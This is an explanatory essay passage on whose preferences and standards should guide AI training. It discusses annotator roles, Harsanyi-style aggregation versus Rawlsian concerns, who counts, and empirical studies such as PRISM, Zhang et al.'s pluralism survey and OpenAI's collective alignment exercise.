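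If the panel has authority, it decides whether the system may print the word, and someone who finds the word offensive might still vote to allow it. If everyone voted as they judged, the word would be allowed by 75 votes to 25. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they lose on one issue but can win on others. A group that makes up a tenth of the population could lose every vote about slurs, which is a reason to give it extra votes or a veto. Extra votes would reverse the 75 to 25 result only if each member's vote counted more than 13.5 times as much as a non-member's.

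### When the roles get mixed up

Developers can't always combine these roles. If designers select a panel for agreeing with them and can overrule it, the panel has no authority of its own. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people should respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

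Annotators may also not know which role they have. InstructGPT's contractors were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It is unclear from this wording whether they should apply the company's policy, the community's standards or their own. Coyne suspects such instructions partly explain why annotators agree so little. If so, some of what looks like carelessness or dissent comes from annotators answering different questions.

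A developer can also mislead the public about its annotators' role by presenting them as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the result. It then appears to share responsibility for any harm, though the responsibility is its own.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because it is their product and nobody else has much claim to a say. Annotators should provide evidence about the facts for medication doses and about community standards for offensiveness. On political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne would give authority to a representative group of the public, although who won is a factual matter.

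This is clearer than asking one group to judge everything, but people may dispute how Coyne sorts the questions. Someone who thinks slurs are wrong whatever the community believes won't accept a poll as the relevant evidence. Even someone who does accept it must decide whether 25% is enough to ban the word. A developer that trains separate reward models for helpfulness and offensiveness must also decide how much weight to give each. Coyne acknowledges this last problem and replies that the same three roles apply, so the developer must again choose among designers, evidence and a representative public.

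### Should everyone count equally?

The best-known argument for adding up everyone's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out for AI. Suppose that people and the AI system all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility function must then have the form

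U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who had the same chance of becoming any of these people, and was neutral about risk, would choose the outcome with the highest average utility.

John Rawls drew a different conclusion from the same thought experiment. He thought people in this position would care most about the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because its average is 5 rather than 4, while Rawls's takes the second because nobody gets less than 4. Gabriel suggests that people who didn't know their place in society might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version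 of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

Equal weights also require a common scale. Multiplying one person's utility function by ten doesn't change which options they prefer, but it gives them ten times as much influence over the total. A Boltzmann-rational model of choice can't supply this scale, because we can infer only the product of reliability and reward from choices. Somebody has to decide what counts as an equal gain for two people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this decision needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide.

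Counting everyone's preferences also requires deciding who "everyone" includes. Baum describes a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves them time but pollutes more, and in one study a car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed it. A car that learns only from passengers gives no standing to the people who live with the pollution, including future generations. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and elections usually exclude them. Animals can't answer a survey, so someone would have to judge on their behalf.

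If AI systems had standing, "one individual, one vote" could break down, because anyone able to copy a system could create more voters. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might change a society's overall values by changing who is in it, through fertility policy or even genocide. A strategyproof method protects against false answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

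Even among people with standing, a standard training procedure may not count everyone equally. If it pools all comparisons, someone who makes 500 has ten times as much influence as someone who makes 50. That may be harmless if both are predicting the designers' judgement, but it is hard to justify if they are supposed to represent the public.

### Expertise and stake

Expertise is a good reason for extra weight when a question has a factual answer, though even the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses applied different standards. On questions of value, it is hard to say who the experts are. Some researchers would prefer to train AI on what people would think after long reflection. Baum objects that careful thought can also lead people to alarming conclusions, such as the philosopher David Benatar's view that it is wrong to have children. If everyone acted on that view, humanity would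 die out. A developer therefore can't assume that reflection improves people's values, though one example doesn't show that it usually makes them worse.

Another view is that the people with the most to lose should get more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators who would suffer most directly from harmful output, or, when people disagree sharply, deferring entirely to whoever objects most strongly. They also consider letting copyright holders veto a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

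They offer two reasons for favouring the people most affected, who may have a stronger moral claim and often know more about the harm. If the targeted group in the lyrics example gets extra weight because of what it knows, an outsider who learned to predict the harm equally well should get the same weight, but that knowledge would not entitle the outsider to it if the group's extra weight comes from a moral claim.

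People can also object strongly to things in which they have little stake. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about others' private lives, including their sexuality, and that some preferences are malicious. If weight depended on strength of feeling, someone furious about a neighbour's relationship might outweigh the neighbour. A developer who weights by stake therefore needs an independent account of which effects on a person count.

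### Can each user decide?

A chatbot could ask each user whether to print slurs in lyrics, or learn their preference with a personalised reward model. This seems sensible for a private conversation, since the user is the person most affected. But many users never change a setting, so someone still has to choose the default.

An assistant's actions can also affect people who aren't using it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. Users' choices can be a poor guide even to what is good for the users themselves. Gabriel's examples include people with addictions and people who have learned to want little because they have had so few opportunities. An assistant that learned from the second group's choices would help them settle for less.

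One remedy is for AI to follow the preferences a user would have if they were rational and well informed. This deals with ignorance, but a rational and informed person can still want to hurt someone. Serving the user's interests instead would rule out helping them harm themselves, but stealing may also be in their interest, and they have no right to do it. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles that limit what users can ask for, and that the main task is to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

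### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that a system's ultimate goal shouldn't be to satisfy preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so their choices are useful evidence about those values. The researchers propose that each system should instead meet standards suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know which of two options is better, and refuse to help harm other people.

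They think RLHF already works a little like this. An annotator who marks a reply as more harmless is usually judging it by a standard, not saying which reply they would enjoy more. In Coyne's terms, the annotator is either giving evidence or extending the designers' judgement, depending on whose standard it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its standards. Agreeing on standards is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. People who disagree about whether a quoted slur is offensive might still accept a rule that a chatbot may quote a slur on request but must never call anyone a slur. They might accept the rule for different reasons. Gabriel, following Rawls, calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

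Agreement can be shallower than it looks, though. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed in what they meant by those words and how they applied them. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

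When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that they *would* agree to, or letting each group run its own system if this hardly affects anyone else. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system can seriously harm another. Hypothetical agreement is also a risky substitute for actual agreement, because somebody has to decide who the parties are and predict what they would accept. A developer that wanted a particular rule could easily persuade itself that everyone would agree to it. Still, a written standard has an advantage over a weighted average of preferences because the people it affects can read it and object.

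### Who has been counted so far?

Early language models mostly learned from people whom developers had hired. The roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT in 2022 weren't meant to represent the public. Coyne quotes the researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers tested how often applicants agreed with them and used 75% agreement as a rough cut-off, so the contractors' role was almost entirely to extend the researchers' own preferences. The contractors still shaped the models through the example answers they wrote and the reward model that the researchers fitted to their comparisons.

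The same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the system were, not for how much they agreed. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which made the workers' judgements less independent.

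Later datasets drew on a wider range of people. PRISM, the scored chatbot conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues tested for consistency, used demographically balanced annotators and focused on conversations about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) went further in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. For most requests, the replies were written to vary either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

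The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. People's average scores centred on the middle of both scales. The models' English replies, however, were almost all secular and self-expressive, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

Part of the spread among people is probably chance. If the relevant requests were evenly divided, each participant answered only about seven on each scale. Scores run from 0 to 1, and someone who chose at random among the survey's prewritten replies would get a score that varied by about 0.15 either way. The models' scores may also contain errors, because another language model classified their replies and was 80–91% accurate on replies whose values were already known. Neither problem easily explains why people centred on the middle and all 21 models leaned the same way.

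Even a perfectly representative panel of annotators can only choose from the replies it sees. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator has no way to show that they would prefer one that mentions faith. When the models each wrote four replies to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. Asking a model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Four standard methods were poor at learning traditional or security-focused preferences from PRISM's original replies, even though those came from 21 models. They did much better with varied replies from just one model.

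Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Meta, where most of the researchers work, has released the dataset for anyone to use. Developers now have better evidence about what people in those countries prefer, but the annotators have no say in how companies use it.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to connect public input to its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All could read English. About a third lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, an average of about 37 people in each. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the exercise can't show what people in most of those countries think.

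Participants judged individual replies, not the Model Spec as a whole. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If participants had split 80 to 20 on every comparison, no single set of rules could have matched more than 80% of their choices. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than what the Spec requires.

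Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on political content. So the public influenced the rules that OpenAI uses to guide training. However, OpenAI published its account before the revised Spec came out, and the account does not compare how the models behaved before and after. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

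OpenAI begins by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion but had no authority. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns, though mainly because people may find the automated parts of the process hard to understand. OpenAI could give a panel authority over a narrow question, such as slurs in song lyrics, by promising beforehand to follow the panel's vote unless the result broke a safety rule it had already published.
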